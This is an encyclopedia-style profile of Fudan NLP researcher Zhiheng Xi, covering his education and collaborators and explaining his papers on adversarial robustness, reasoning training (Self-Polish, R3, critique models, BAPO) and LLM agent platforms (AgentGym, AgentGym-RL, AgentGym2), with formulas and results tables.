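# Zhiheng Xi: Research on Language-Model Reasoning and Agents at Fudan University

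## Education, advisers and posts

Zhiheng Xi is a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Xi is best known as first author of *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, an 86-page survey from 2023. It covers agents, systems in which a language model takes actions, such as browsing a website, instead of only answering questions. Xi later led the AgentGym series, which began with *AgentGym* (2024), a platform of 14 environments and 89 tasks for training and testing such agents.

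The Fudan group's papers usually have many authors, so a name on a paper is little evidence of what that person contributed. By convention, the first author did most of the work and the last few supervised it. Xi has 18 papers at the 2026 meetings of ACL and EMNLP, two of the field's main conferences, and is first author of one of them.

### Language models, agents and how they learn

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. This ability is enough for it to write and answer questions. An LLM-based agent runs the model in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and continues until the task ends. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a website, a game, a simulator or a set of software tools.

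Xi's group often uses a simulated online shop called WebShop. Suppose a customer wants a blue rain jacket, size medium, for under $60. The agent types a search, and the shop returns a page of results. The agent opens the first jacket, which comes only in black, so it goes back, opens another, selects the size and buys it. The shop then scores how well the purchase matches the request.

The full record of such an attempt is a trajectory. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write it as

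τ = {u, (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T)}

where u is the instruction, each a is an action and each o is the observation that comes back. An action here includes the model's written reasoning as well as the command it sends. When the attempt ends, the environment returns a reward R(τ) between 0 and 1.

There are two main ways to make an agent better at this. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to imitate example trajectories step by step, which works only if somebody has good examples to offer. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. The aim is to raise the average reward J(θ), where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and the simplest rule for doing so is

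∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | u, sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | u, sₜ) is the probability that the model takes action aₜ, given the instruction u and everything that has happened so far, sₜ. The rule moves θ in the direction that makes the actions of well-rewarded attempts more probable. Its weakness is that one number, R(τ), multiplies every term in the sum, so an agent that bought the right jacket after a pointless detour gets as much credit for the detour as for the purchase. These errors average out over many attempts, but the estimates are noisy and training can become unstable. Xi and colleagues therefore use GRPO, running each task eight times and judging each attempt relative to the others.

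The choice between imitation and trial and error runs through much of Xi's later work. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, for example, set out to train agents by RL alone, with no SFT beforehand. (The Huang in that byline is Jixuan Huang, who shares first authorship with Xi, and not the adviser Xuanjing Huang.)

### From Nanjing to Fudan

The fullest account of Xi's education is a short first-person biography on Underline, a site that hosts recordings of conference talks. Xi earned a bachelor's degree at Nanjing University, advised by Jia Liu, and completed an internship at Microsoft's cloud-computing business, Azure, in 2021. When the biography was written, Xi was a second-year master's student in the Fudan NLP Group, advised by Tao Gui, Qi Zhang and Xuanjing Huang. The biography doesn't give years for either degree or describe the work at Microsoft.

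The biography is also undated. Xi mentions a recent turn towards language models and agents, which suggests it was written in 2023, the year of the survey, or later. Xi's first conference paper with the Fudan advisers, on making models harder to fool, appeared in 2022. Both facts would fit a master's course that began in 2022 and a biography from the academic year 2023–24, but this is an inference. The link with Nanjing may have continued after the degree, as a Jia Liu co-wrote *Self-Polish*, a 2023 paper on reasoning that Xi led from Fudan.

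Xi's career after the master's is harder to establish, and Xi's current role is unconfirmed. Xi's profile on GitHub, the code-sharing site, listed Fudan University as the affiliation in June 2024. So do the papers Xi led in September 2025 and March 2026, and the newest, *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from July 2026. On all three papers, Xi is a joint first author and a corresponding author, one of the people who answer for a paper after publication. The other corresponding authors are Xi's advisers. Master's students usually have a less senior role, so the most likely explanation is a doctorate at Fudan, though a research post there would also fit the evidence. Neither these papers nor Xi's profiles on Underline, GitHub and Hugging Face (a site where researchers share models and data) give a start date for a doctorate, a graduation date or a job title.

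### The Fudan group and Xi's collaborators

In December 2025, Fudan University listed seven teachers in its NLP group. Xuanjing Huang, Xipeng Qiu and Qi Zhang are professors. Yaqian Zhou, Xiaoqing Zheng and Zhongyu Wei are associate professors. Tao Gui is a "pre-tenured" associate professor, meaning the post is not yet permanent.

Huang, Xi's most senior adviser, heads the group and works on natural language processing and large language models. Huang received a doctorate in computer science from Fudan in 1998 and was a visiting scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2008–09. Huang's undated home page lists more than 200 papers, over 30,000 citations, and a seat on the executive committee of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body.

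Gui's and Zhang's roles are harder to distinguish because they co-author so many papers. With Xi, they have published on adversarial robustness (a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone slightly alters its inputs to mislead it), learning from human preferences, tool use, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network). Both are also senior authors on *LLMEval-Fair*, a 30-month evaluation comparing nearly 60 models. Gui seems to be the one who leads big engineering projects, and he was Xi's only senior co-author on a 2023 tutorial about language-model safety.

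The author lists of computational-linguistics conferences give a rough measure of how close these ties are. Gui is a co-author on 46 of Xi's papers, Huang on 42 and Qi Zhang on 35. However, the records divide the common name Qi Zhang among several people, with nine more papers under a second entry and two under a third. Adding these figures would be a mistake because *AgentGym2* alone has two authors called Qi Zhang, but the adviser's true total could still be well above 35. The records also divide the name of Rui Zheng, who worked with Xi on the early robustness papers, with nine papers under one entry and eight under another.

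Among the other collaborators, Shihan Dou stands out with 14 papers, including two from 2024 that Dou led, on code generation and on keeping a model from forgetting facts during fine-tuning. Junjie Ye, who has led several of the group's papers on tool use, has nine. These figures somewhat understate the collaborations because they leave out machine-learning conferences such as ICML, where Xi published a first-author paper on reasoning in 2024. Even so, the papers are concentrated enough among a few people to show that Xi has worked almost entirely inside one group, under the same three advisers, since 2022.

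### Ties outside Fudan

Some of Xi's co-authors work at companies or other research institutions. *AgentGym-RL* has 23 authors, five of whom work at ByteDance Seed, the AI research arm of the company behind TikTok. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* has 14 authors, including three at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, and one at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. *AgentGym2* has one co-author each from Zhejiang University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Peking University and CAMEL-AI, an open-source agent project. All three papers list only Fudan as Xi's affiliation, so they are not evidence that Xi has worked at any of these organisations.

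Xi has a closer connection to the Shanghai Innovation Institute, although this one is also through other people. *AgentGym-RL* lists the institute as a second affiliation for Gui and another Fudan author, Zuxuan Wu, but not for Xi. The institute is also a founding partner of Nex, a project to build agents and the software around them. The institute's *Nexus of Agentic Intelligence* lists the companies Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, Mosi Intelligence and KuafuAI among the other partners.

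Xi is one of many contributors to *Nex-N1* (2025), the Nex-AGI Team's technical report on the Nex project's first models, and Gui is among the project leads. The report gives affiliations for the team as a whole, so it is unclear from the report whether Xi took part as a Fudan student, as an employee or in some other capacity. In June 2026 Xi's Hugging Face profile showed membership of three organisations, AgentGym, MathCritique and Nex AGI. This is weaker evidence, because membership links an account to a group's shared page and does not establish employment.

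When Xi and colleagues tested 15 models on *AgentGym2*, the larger Nex-N1 model scored highest among the open-source ones, with 32.19 against 21.66 for DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-5 scored far higher than either. Xi helped to make both the test and Nex-N1. That does not make the result wrong, but an outside replication would be stronger evidence.

A second large project follows the same pattern. *Atria Dawn*, released in September 2026, describes an agent model for research and engineering built on a 744-billion-parameter network from the Chinese company Z.ai. Gui leads the project with Honglin Guo, a regular co-author of Xi's, and Zhang and Huang are advisers. Xi is one of about 90 contributors, a tier below the 34 core contributors, and the list again gives no individual affiliations. Xi's advisers have clearly moved into building full-scale models, and Xi has followed them in a supporting role,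 though Xi's specific work is not public.

### Citations

The available citation figures for Xi are hard to trust. Awesome Speech Audio, a site that aggregates paper statistics, showed 1,983 citations on 30 May 2026, but it covered only 17 papers. Xi's Hugging Face page listed 22 the following month and omitted several others, so the total is almost certainly higher. Xi's output has grown fast. dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed 13 conference papers by September 2024, fewer than Xi published at ACL and EMNLP in 2026 alone.

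The 2023 survey accounts for 1,639 of the citations to Xi's papers, or 83%. Next come *StepCoder*, on code generation, with 88 (Xi was tenth of 16 authors) and *AgentGym* with 83. Interest on GitHub, where users star projects they want to keep track of, was similarly uneven. In November 2024 the survey's companion reading list had about 6,800 stars, and the code for *AgentGym* had 346. Researchers routinely cite surveys when they introduce a subject, whether or not they use anything in them. The figures are therefore good evidence that Xi's survey became a standard reference on agents, but much weaker evidence of how many people have adopted the methods Xi developed.

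## From robust text classifiers to reasoning in language models

Xi's first-author work outside agents begins with text classifiers that are easy to fool and moves on to teaching language models to reason. The papers from before 2025 used models that are now obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. One problem they address, how to train a model on a long solution when only the final answer is easy to check, is still open.

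### Adversarial robustness and early-bird tickets

A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. An attacker can often reverse its verdict by misspelling a word or swapping in a few synonyms, changes that a human reader would hardly notice. A common defence is adversarial training. For each training example x with correct label y, the computer searches for the small change δ that does the most damage, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to get the label right anyway:

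min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here f is the classifier, L measures its error and ε caps the size of the change δ. Words can't change by small amounts, so δ alters the numbers that represent them inside the model. The search for δ adds several rounds of computation to every training step. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (Xi, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) found that PGD, the standard form of adversarial training, took 7 to 10 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

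Xi and Rui Zheng, who share first authorship, looked for a saving in the "lottery ticket" hypothesis. This holds that a large network contains a much smaller subnetwork, the winning ticket, which performs as well when trained alone. Other researchers had already found tickets that were also robust, but only after a long search. Xi and Zheng noticed that the outline of a robust ticket settles after only 0.15 to 0.3 epochs, where an epoch is one full pass through the training data. Their method has three steps:

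1. Give every attention head and intermediate neuron in BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, an importance score. Run adversarial training with a penalty that pushes the scores of unneeded parts towards zero.
2. Every 0.05 epochs, check which parts would survive if training stopped there. End the search when the list has barely changed five times in a row.
3. Remove a sixth of the heads and 20–40% of the neurons, reset the remaining weights to their original values and finish with ordinary fine-tuning.

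The whole process ran 12.6 times as fast as PGD on IMDB film reviews, 13.7 times as fast on the shorter reviews in SST-2 and 7 times as fast on AG News. On IMDB, the pruned model classified 63.8% of reviews correctly under an attack that substitutes synonyms, compared with 30.2% for PGD and 11.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. It was 1.4 points less accurate than PGD on unaltered reviews. The results on the other datasets were less striking, and on AG News PGD withstood one of the three attacks better.

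The size of the speed-up also depends on the comparison. It is roughly five- to tenfold against FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that was already somewhat faster than PGD. Most of the saving comes from switching to ordinary fine-tuning, so it is surprising that the model stays robust. This robustness seems to come from the choice of subnetwork. When Xi and colleagues pruned BERT at random instead, accuracy under attack on IMDB fell to 6.2%.

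*Connectivity Patterns are Task Embeddings* (Xi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses subnetworks to predict which task a model should train on first in order to do better on another. If each task relies on different parts of BERT, the list of parts that survive pruning can serve as a fingerprint of the task. Each fingerprint takes up only 4,626 bytes, and the search for it can stop early under the same rule as before. More similar fingerprints were associated with larger gains for 16 of 19 target tasks. However, a full five-epoch search ranked the candidate tasks better than one stopped early, especially for question answering with little data.

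### Self-Polish: rewriting the question

Language models that solve word problems have a similar weakness to classifiers, in that an irrelevant sentence can throw them off. Xi, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Polish*, dealt with this without any training. Most methods of the time tried to improve the model's answer. The best known, chain-of-thought prompting, shows the model worked solutions so that it writes out its own reasoning. Self-Polish improves the question instead. Take this invented problem:

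> A baker makes 6 trays of rolls in the morning. The shop next door sells 40 newspapers. In the afternoon the baker makes 4 more trays. Each tray holds 12 rolls, and 20 rolls remain at closing time. How many rolls did the baker sell?

The model first answers the problem as it stands. Suppose it adds in the newspapers and gets 140. A prompt then asks the model to rewrite the problem, with examples that show how to drop irrelevant facts, group related ones and combine them where possible:

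> A baker makes 10 trays of 12 rolls each. At closing time 20 rolls remain. How many rolls did the baker sell?

This time the model answers 100. The two answers differ, so it rewrites the problem again ("A baker makes 120 rolls and has 20 left") and still gets 100. The process stops because two successive answers agree. If no two successive answers agree, it stops after two rewrites by default and takes the last answer.

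Xi and Senjie Jin, again as equal first authors, tested this on five sets of maths problems: GSM8K, AQuA, SVAMP, MultiArith and MathQA. With OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and no chain of thought, the best version raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 42.5%. Most of the gain came from MultiArith, which rose from 35.1% to 56.7%, while MathQA did not change. Chain-of-thought prompting alone brought the average to 62.6%, and Self-Polish then added at most 1.4 points. The two techniques probably overlap, since most of the arithmetic is already done in the second rewrite above.

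Rewriting can also lose information. With chain of thought, one version of Self-Polish lowered accuracy on MultiArith from 90.8% to 88.5%. Xi and colleagues acknowledged that the stopping rule is another weak point. It checks whether two answers match, not whether the rewritten problem is any good, so the process could stop when both answers are wrong.

### Reverse curriculum reinforcement learning

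Prompting doesn't change the model. Training it to reason better requires deciding which of its attempts to reward. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. It needs only an answer key, but it gives good and bad steps the same reward, as with the shopping agent's detour. Process supervision scores every step, which shows where any mistake occurred, but skilled people have to label the steps, or at least enough of them to train a model to label the rest.

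Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get much of the benefit of process supervision from an answer key alone. They call the method R³. Xi is the first of four equal first authors. The method needs one correct solution to each training problem. Suppose the baker sells the rolls at $0.50 each and the question is how much money the baker took:

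1. 6 + 4 = 10 trays
2. 10 × 12 = 120 rolls
3. 120 − 20 = 100 rolls sold
4. 100 × $0.50 = $50

Training starts near the end of the solution, with the model given the question and steps 1 to 3 and writing only step 4. If the answer is wrong, the mistake must be in step 4. Next, the model is given steps 1 and 2 and writes steps 3 and 4. It can already do step 4 fairly reliably, so a wrong answer is probably due to a mistake in step 3. The starting point then moves back to the end of step 1, and finally to the question alone, where the method becomes ordinary outcome-supervised RL. The reward always depends only on whether the final answer is right, but the starting point narrows down where an error could be.

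In mathematical terms, R³ changes where the sum in the basic RL rule begins. If the correct solution supplies the first k actions, the rule becomes

∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σₜ₌ₖ₊₁ᵀ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ₋₁) ]

so the reward R adjusts only the part that the model wrote. (In the actual method each action is a token, and there are usually five or six starting points per solution, at line breaks where possible.) A late start also makes rewards easier to find. A model that gets each step right one time in four would complete all four steps in only 1 of 256 attempts, but would complete the last step in 1 of 4. Xi and colleagues argue that the time needed to learn a solution therefore grows in proportion to its length, and not exponentially.

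The main experiments used Llama2-7B on eight tasks, two each in maths, logic puzzles with conflicting information, reading comprehension, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training method | GSM8K (%) | Average of eight tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt only | 15.1 | 35.4 |
| SFT | 41.6 | 60.2 |
| Ordinary RL | 44.7 | 61.5 |
| Reverse curriculum, strictly in stages | 47.7 | 62.8 |
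| R³, all starting points mixed | 50.5 | 65.6 |

The strict backward march that gives the method its name was only 1.3 points better than ordinary RL. Accuracy dropped whenever training moved to a new stage, perhaps because the model had become too used to short endings. The final version therefore mixes all the starting points throughout training, and this accounts for most of the 4.1-point gain. Practice from many points in a solution seems to matter more than the order in which they come. (Xi returned to training in stages with ScalingInter-RL, a 2025 method for agents.)

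Xi and colleagues also trained three models to solve GSM8K problems by writing short Python programs. R³ beat ordinary RL by 4.2 points on average and brought CodeLlama-7B to 74.2%, not far below GPT-3.5-Turbo's 78.0%. However, the gains on GSM8K were sensitive to tuning. In the version with written reasoning, the model received a small reward for any numerical answer, even a wrong one. Without that reward, accuracy fell to 44.6%, no better than ordinary RL. Doubling the penalty for diverging from the original model had much the same effect.

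R³'s need for correct solutions is a more basic limit. This matters little when a dataset already includes them, and SFT needs them too. But R³ can't start partway through a solution that nobody has written, so it helps least on problems that people can't yet solve. The step-level signal is also only approximate, because a model can make a mistake and still reach the right answer, and the reward will then reinforce the mistake.

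### Critique models and Critique-RL

A second model can also supply information about individual steps. An actor model solves the problem, a critic model comments on the solution, and the actor tries again. Xi and Dingwen Yang were equal first authors of *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024), for which they and their colleagues built a dataset of 76,321 critiques to train such critics. They deliberately produced flawed solutions, often recording where the error was, and had GPT-4o comment on each step. An actor then made ten attempts to repair each solution, and they kept a critique only if more than three attempts succeeded.

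With an 8-billion-parameter critic, a Llama3-8B actor's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.3% on GSM8K and from 17.2% to 24.3% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. A 70-billion-parameter critic raised it to 76.9% and 33.9%. Some of the improvement may come from the critic solving the problem itself. In the example that Xi and colleagues print, the critic points out the faulty step and also gives the correct final answer.

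Critics also helped during training. A model can improve by solving practice problems and training on its own correct solutions, but it tends to collect many solutions to easy problems and few to hard ones. Xi and colleagues had the critic comment on failed attempts so that the actor could correct some of them. Training with the critic gave 75.5% accuracy on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH, compared with 64.6% and 20.2% without it. Using a critic at test time then added almost nothing, which suggests that the actor had already learned most of what the critic's feedback could add.

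This approach still depended on a stronger model, GPT-4o, to write the critiques. *Critique-RL* (2025), on which Xi and Jixuan Huang are equal first authors, removed that dependence by training the critic with RL. The obvious reward, based on whether the actor's second attempt was correct, produced overly cautious critics that preserved correct answers but left many wrong ones uncorrected. An extra reward for corrected mistakes had the opposite effect, and critics led the actor to abandon correct answers. Neither reward made the critic reliably better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

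Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward when its verdict on the original solution matches the answer key. In the second, it earns a reward when the actor's revised answer is correct, plus a smaller reward, weighted at 0.2, for a correct verdict. A penalty in the second stage keeps the critic close to its first-stage version. The critic needs the answer key only during training.

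With Qwen2.5-7B as both actor and critic, Critique-RL raised accuracy over an actor with no critic by an average of 9.0 points on three familiar benchmarks and 5.7 points on two new ones. It also beat a stronger baseline, CTRL, by about 3.9 points on the three familiar benchmarks. CTRL, introduced by Xie and colleagues in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also trains critics by RL and was designed for code. Critique-RL's separate first stage may not be essential, since a smaller model scored 47.6% on MATH without it and 48.6% with it.

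Both papers present critics as a step towards scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. One result from 2024 supports this, as a 3-billion-parameter critic improved the MATH scores of actors with up to 14 billion parameters. But the main tests used problems with known answers, where oversight is easiest.

### BAPO

By late 2025 Xi was also working on the stability of RL. Generating solutions is slow, so developers like to reuse solutions from earlier versions of the model, but training on this stale data can become unstable or collapse. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) traced much of this problem to clipping, a common safeguard against large updates. Xi and Xin Guo are equal first authors.

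Clipping depends on the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the model generated it. In a successful solution, a token stops contributing to the update once this ratio passes a limit, typically 1.2. This affects unlikely tokens most. A token that goes from 80% to 90% has a ratio of 1.125 and still contributes, but one that goes from 1% to 2% has a ratio of 2 and does not. The model therefore keeps reinforcing the tokens it already favors and explores less and less. Failed solutions add to the problem because they are common early in training and tend to be longer, so penalties outweigh rewards.

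BAPO (balanced policy optimization with adaptive clipping) resets the clipping limits for each batch. It raises the upper limit in small steps to include more unlikely tokens from successful solutions, and raises the lower limit to exclude more unlikely tokens from failed ones. It stops when the successful solutions supply a chosen share of the training signal or the limits reach a preset maximum.

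A 32-billion-parameter model trained with BAPO scored 87.1% on the 2024 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 80.0% on the 2025 papers. It outscored two commercial systems of the time, o3-mini at its medium setting and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because these scores also depend on the starting model and the training data, a controlled comparison is better evidence for the method. In that comparison, BAPO beat both the baseline and a fixed, higher upper limit at every level of staleness that Xi and colleagues tried.

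### How later reasoning training compares

Better base models explain much of the progress since R³. In 2024, R³ brought Llama2-7B to 50.5% on GSM8K. A year later, the Qwen2.5-7B actor in Critique-RL scored 75.7% without a critic.

The training methods have changed too. R³ adjusts where an attempt begins, so it needs a correct solution. Newer methods from papers Xi co-authored let the model attempt the whole problem and divide up the credit afterwards. *RLPgR* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits each attempt into milestones, works out which ones depend on which, and adjusts each milestone's share of the credit by a small factor. Whether the attempt as a whole counts as good or bad still depends on the final answer. On five maths benchmarks, the method was competitive with strong outcome- and process-based methods, a more modest result than R³ reported against its own baselines.

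In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026) do something similar for models that search for information, and their method beats standard GRPO by 5.0% with Qwen3-8B. Neither method needs a correct solution to start from, but both need another model to supply information about individual steps. RLPgR uses a model trained with labels from a proprietary system, and the search method uses a language model that judges each round.

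## Building, training and testing language-model agents

Xi's work on agents began with a survey of the field in 2023. He then worked on a shared platform in 2024, a method for training agents by trial and error in 2025, and a harder test in 2026. The scores on the 2026 test are a reason to read the earlier results more cautiously.

### The 2023 survey

The survey that Xi led in September 2023 divides an agent into three parts. The brain is the language model, with its memory, its knowledge and its ability to reason and plan. Perception turns text, images, sound or other signals into something the model can use. Action is what the agent can do, such as writing text, using a tool or moving a robot.

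In one task from WebArena, a set of imitation websites that Xi's group later used for training, the agent must find a trending post on a forum called "pittsburgh" and subscribe to it. Perception turns the web page into a numbered list of links, buttons and text. The brain keeps track of the task and, since Pittsburgh isn't among the forums on the page, selects a search for it. Action issues the command to type "pittsburgh" into the search box. The site returns a new page, and the cycle repeats. The scheme is useful for locating faults, because if the list leaves out the subscribe button, better reasoning won't help. The boundaries between the parts are loose, though, since a model that reads images directly does part of the perceiving itself.

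The survey then discusses uses for a single agent, such as doing a routine job, looking for new scientific results or trying to survive in an open-ended game. Several agents can divide up a job or criticise each other's answers. People can give an agent instructions and feedback, or work with it more as an equal partner. The survey also covers simulated societies of agents and, more briefly, the risks.

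Lei Wang and colleagues had released another widely read survey a few weeks earlier. Theirs divides an agent into a profile, a memory, a planner and an action module, and gives more attention to how researchers build and evaluate agents. Xi's survey is broader, covering topics from the philosophical origins of the idea of an agent to agent societies, and it treats perception as a separate component. That breadth probably helped make it a standard reference.

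### AgentGym and AgentEvol

Training one agent on many tasks is difficult in practice because each game or website has its own software and commands. *AgentGym*, on which Xi is the first of three equal first authors, runs every environment as a separate web service behind a shared interface. The agent always replies in the same format, a thought followed by an action. The environments include online shopping (WebShop), household chores, word games, a crafting game modelled on Minecraft and database queries. The collection is less varied than its 89 tasks suggest, since 70 of them come from two environments: BabyAI, a grid of rooms and doors, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory.

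The platform came with a training method, AgentEvol, in which an agent learns from its own successes:

1. Fine-tune a model on 6,130 example trajectories from human annotators and strong models such as GPT-4-Turbo.
2. Let the resulting agent attempt a larger set of tasks, once each, without examples to copy.
3. Keep the attempts that earned full reward and discard the rest.
4. Add the successes to the original examples and fine-tune the initial agent on the combined set.
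5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new agent, for four rounds in all.

Step 4 maximises

J(θ) = E[ r(τ) · log π(τ | e, u) ]

where π(τ | e, u) is the probability that the agent produces trajectory τ, given environment e and instruction u. The reward r is 1 for a success and 0 for anything else, so this amounts to SFT on the agent's own successful attempts. Xi's team derived the method from a lower bound on the chance of success:

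log P(success) ≥ E_q[ log p(success | τ) ] − KL(q ‖ π)

Here q is any distribution over trajectories, and KL measures how far q is from the agent's distribution π. Steps 2 and 3 raise the bound by choosing the best q, which is the current agent's attempts weighted by their reward. Step 4 then moves π towards q. The method collects data and trains on it separately, which makes it more stable than ordinary RL, but it doesn't use failed attempts. Xi's team also tried training on pairs of successful and failed attempts, but this gave lower scores in all four environments they checked.

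AgentEvol is most usefully compared with an agent that also started from Llama-2-Chat-7B but learned by imitation alone, from 14,485 examples. AgentEvol did better in seven of 11 environments, tied in one and did worse in three. It scored 76.5 against 73.5 on WebShop and 82.7 against 74.2 on BabyAI, but only 38.0 against 74.5 on SciWorld. The SciWorld examples are the longest in the collection, at about 20 turns each, so AgentEvol probably succeeded too rarely there to gather much to learn from.

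New tasks improved the agent's performance more than extra attempts at each task. When the agent could explore only the tasks from its first round of training, its BabyAI score rose from 69.3 to 70.7. With the full set of tasks, it reached 82.9. Making three attempts per task instead of one added less than a point.

The 2025 conference version of *AgentGym* describes the results as comparable to those of commercial models, which is true in some environments. AgentEvol beat GPT-4-Turbo in four of the 11, including WebShop, where GPT-4-Turbo scored 15.5. GPT-4-Turbo scored higher in the other seven, mostly by a wide margin, without the training in these environments that AgentEvol had.

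### AgentGym-RL and ScalingInter-RL

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that refine an agent on stored trajectories from online methods, in which the agent improves by RL as it explores. AgentEvol is closer to the stored-trajectory methods. Xi's group moved to online RL with AgentGym-RL in September 2025.

AgentGym-RL has three modules. The environment module runs each website, game or simulator as a service that can report its current state, list the available actions, carry one out or reset itself. The agent module turns each observation into reasoning and an action. The training module collects the trajectories and updates the model. Because the modules are separate, a researcher can add a new game without rewriting the training code. Long training runs also exposed faults in the environments. TextCraft, a crafting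 game, kept copying a list until it ran out of memory and crashed, so Xi and colleagues repaired it.

The objective and the basic training rule are the same as for the shopping agent. The main algorithm in the experiments is again GRPO, which turns the reward rᵢ of attempt i into a relative score:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. If all eight fail, each counts as zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

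The interaction horizon, the largest number of turns an agent may take in one attempt, affects how often this happens. On web-search questions, a limit of ten turns brought quick early progress, but the agent then began to repeat itself and training collapsed. A limit of five was stable, but progress levelled off. ScalingInter-RL therefore starts with a short horizon and raises it in stages:

K ≤ hₜ in stage t, with h₁ < h₂ < … < hₙ

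where K is the number of turns the agent takes. One schedule that Xi and colleagues tested allows 5, 8 and then 10 turns, with a change every 100 training steps. Suppose the question is which of two films had the older director. The agent needs two searches to identify the directors, two more to find their birth dates and a fifth turn to answer.

- **Steps 1–100, five turns:** The agent succeeds only if every search works first time, so training favours direct searches. Questions that need six turns never earn a reward.
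- **Steps 101–200, eight turns:** The agent has three turns to spare. If a search brings up the wrong person with the same name, it can notice and try again.
- **From step 201, ten turns:** Longer questions come within reach, and by now the agent has learned not to waste turns.

Like Xi's earlier reverse curriculum, this makes early training easier, but it doesn't need a worked solution. The exact schedule seems to matter little. Seven versions scored between 36.8% and 39.1% on 400 search questions, compared with 34.0% for ordinary RL, and differences of a point or two between schedules could easily be chance.

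### How the trained agents compared with commercial models

Xi and colleagues report an average gain of 33.65 points for open models. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B, the larger of the two models they trained, give almost the same figure, 34.0:

| Environment | Untrained (%) | Ordinary RL (%) | ScalingInter-RL (%) | OpenAI o3 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 |
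| Deep Search (web search) | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 49.5 | 36.5 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 | 94.4 | 87.8 |
| SciWorld (laboratory) | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 41.5 | 12.5 |
| Average | 27.7 | 57.5 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 51.8 |

Ordinary RL accounts for about 30 of the 34 points, and the staged horizon adds the other four. Gains were largest in simulated worlds with clear rules and smaller on websites and search. The WebArena test has only 50 tasks, and the staged method's advantage there is just two tasks. The test also excludes tasks that change a site's content, because these would interfere with attempts running in parallel.

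Xi and colleagues first claimed in September 2025 that their trained agent matched or surpassed o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they kept the claim in the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Newer models have since overtaken both commercial models, but the claim needed qualifying even at the time. The agent beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by ten points on average and came within a point of o3, but o3 won in three of the five environments and would have led by almost five points if SciWorld were excluded. The small model had also been trained in these environments, while the commercial models were given only a prompt. The result is good evidence that training can make a small, cheap model very good at particular tasks, but much weaker evidence about general ability.

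On the Pittsburgh task, the untrained model found the forum, then spent its last twelve turns clicking the same line of text. The trained agent ran into an error page, went back, used the search box and subscribed. In one SciWorld attempt, the trained agent had to measure the melting point of water, but the simulator wouldn't accept its command to focus on the water. It answered from the known melting point of ice, 0°C, without measuring anything, and scored zero. It also scored zero on mixing chemicals, where o3 scored 40%. On websites, it sometimes reached the right page and then got sidetracked by needless clicking and scrolling.

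Xi and colleagues acknowledge that their agents do well in familiar environments but that adapting to new ones remains a challenge. In Xi's slides for ICLR 2026, they make a related criticism of earlier work, saying that agents that perform well only in toy settings struggle in the real world and that varied environments are a prerequisite for doing better.

### AgentGym2

AgentGym2, which appeared at ACL 2026 with Xi and Dingwen Yang as equal first authors, moves the test closer to those real-world conditions. It has 437 tasks in 27 domains. Earlier versions gave the agent clear instructions and the right commands for each game. In AgentGym2, the agent has to work out how to do each task using general tools (a browser, a search engine, file readers, image and audio tools, and a place to run code), with access to the open internet and up to 100 turns.

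In the 182 tool-use tasks, the agent must combine tools or find new ones. One task is to forecast China's GDP, which requires the agent to find the World Bank's online data tools and combine them with its own code. In the 57 data-analysis tasks, the agent must first clean messy files. The 198 search tasks are vague, and 84 of them also contain false details, as might happen when someone half remembers an anime series.

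Xi and colleagues ran each task three times. The 15 entries count Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B twice, with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

| Model | Tool use (%) | Data analysis (%) | Search (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.7 | 39.2 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 37.2 |
| Nex-N1-671B | 29.3 | 29.8 | 35.5 | 32.2 |
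| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.3 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 19.6 | 13.5 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
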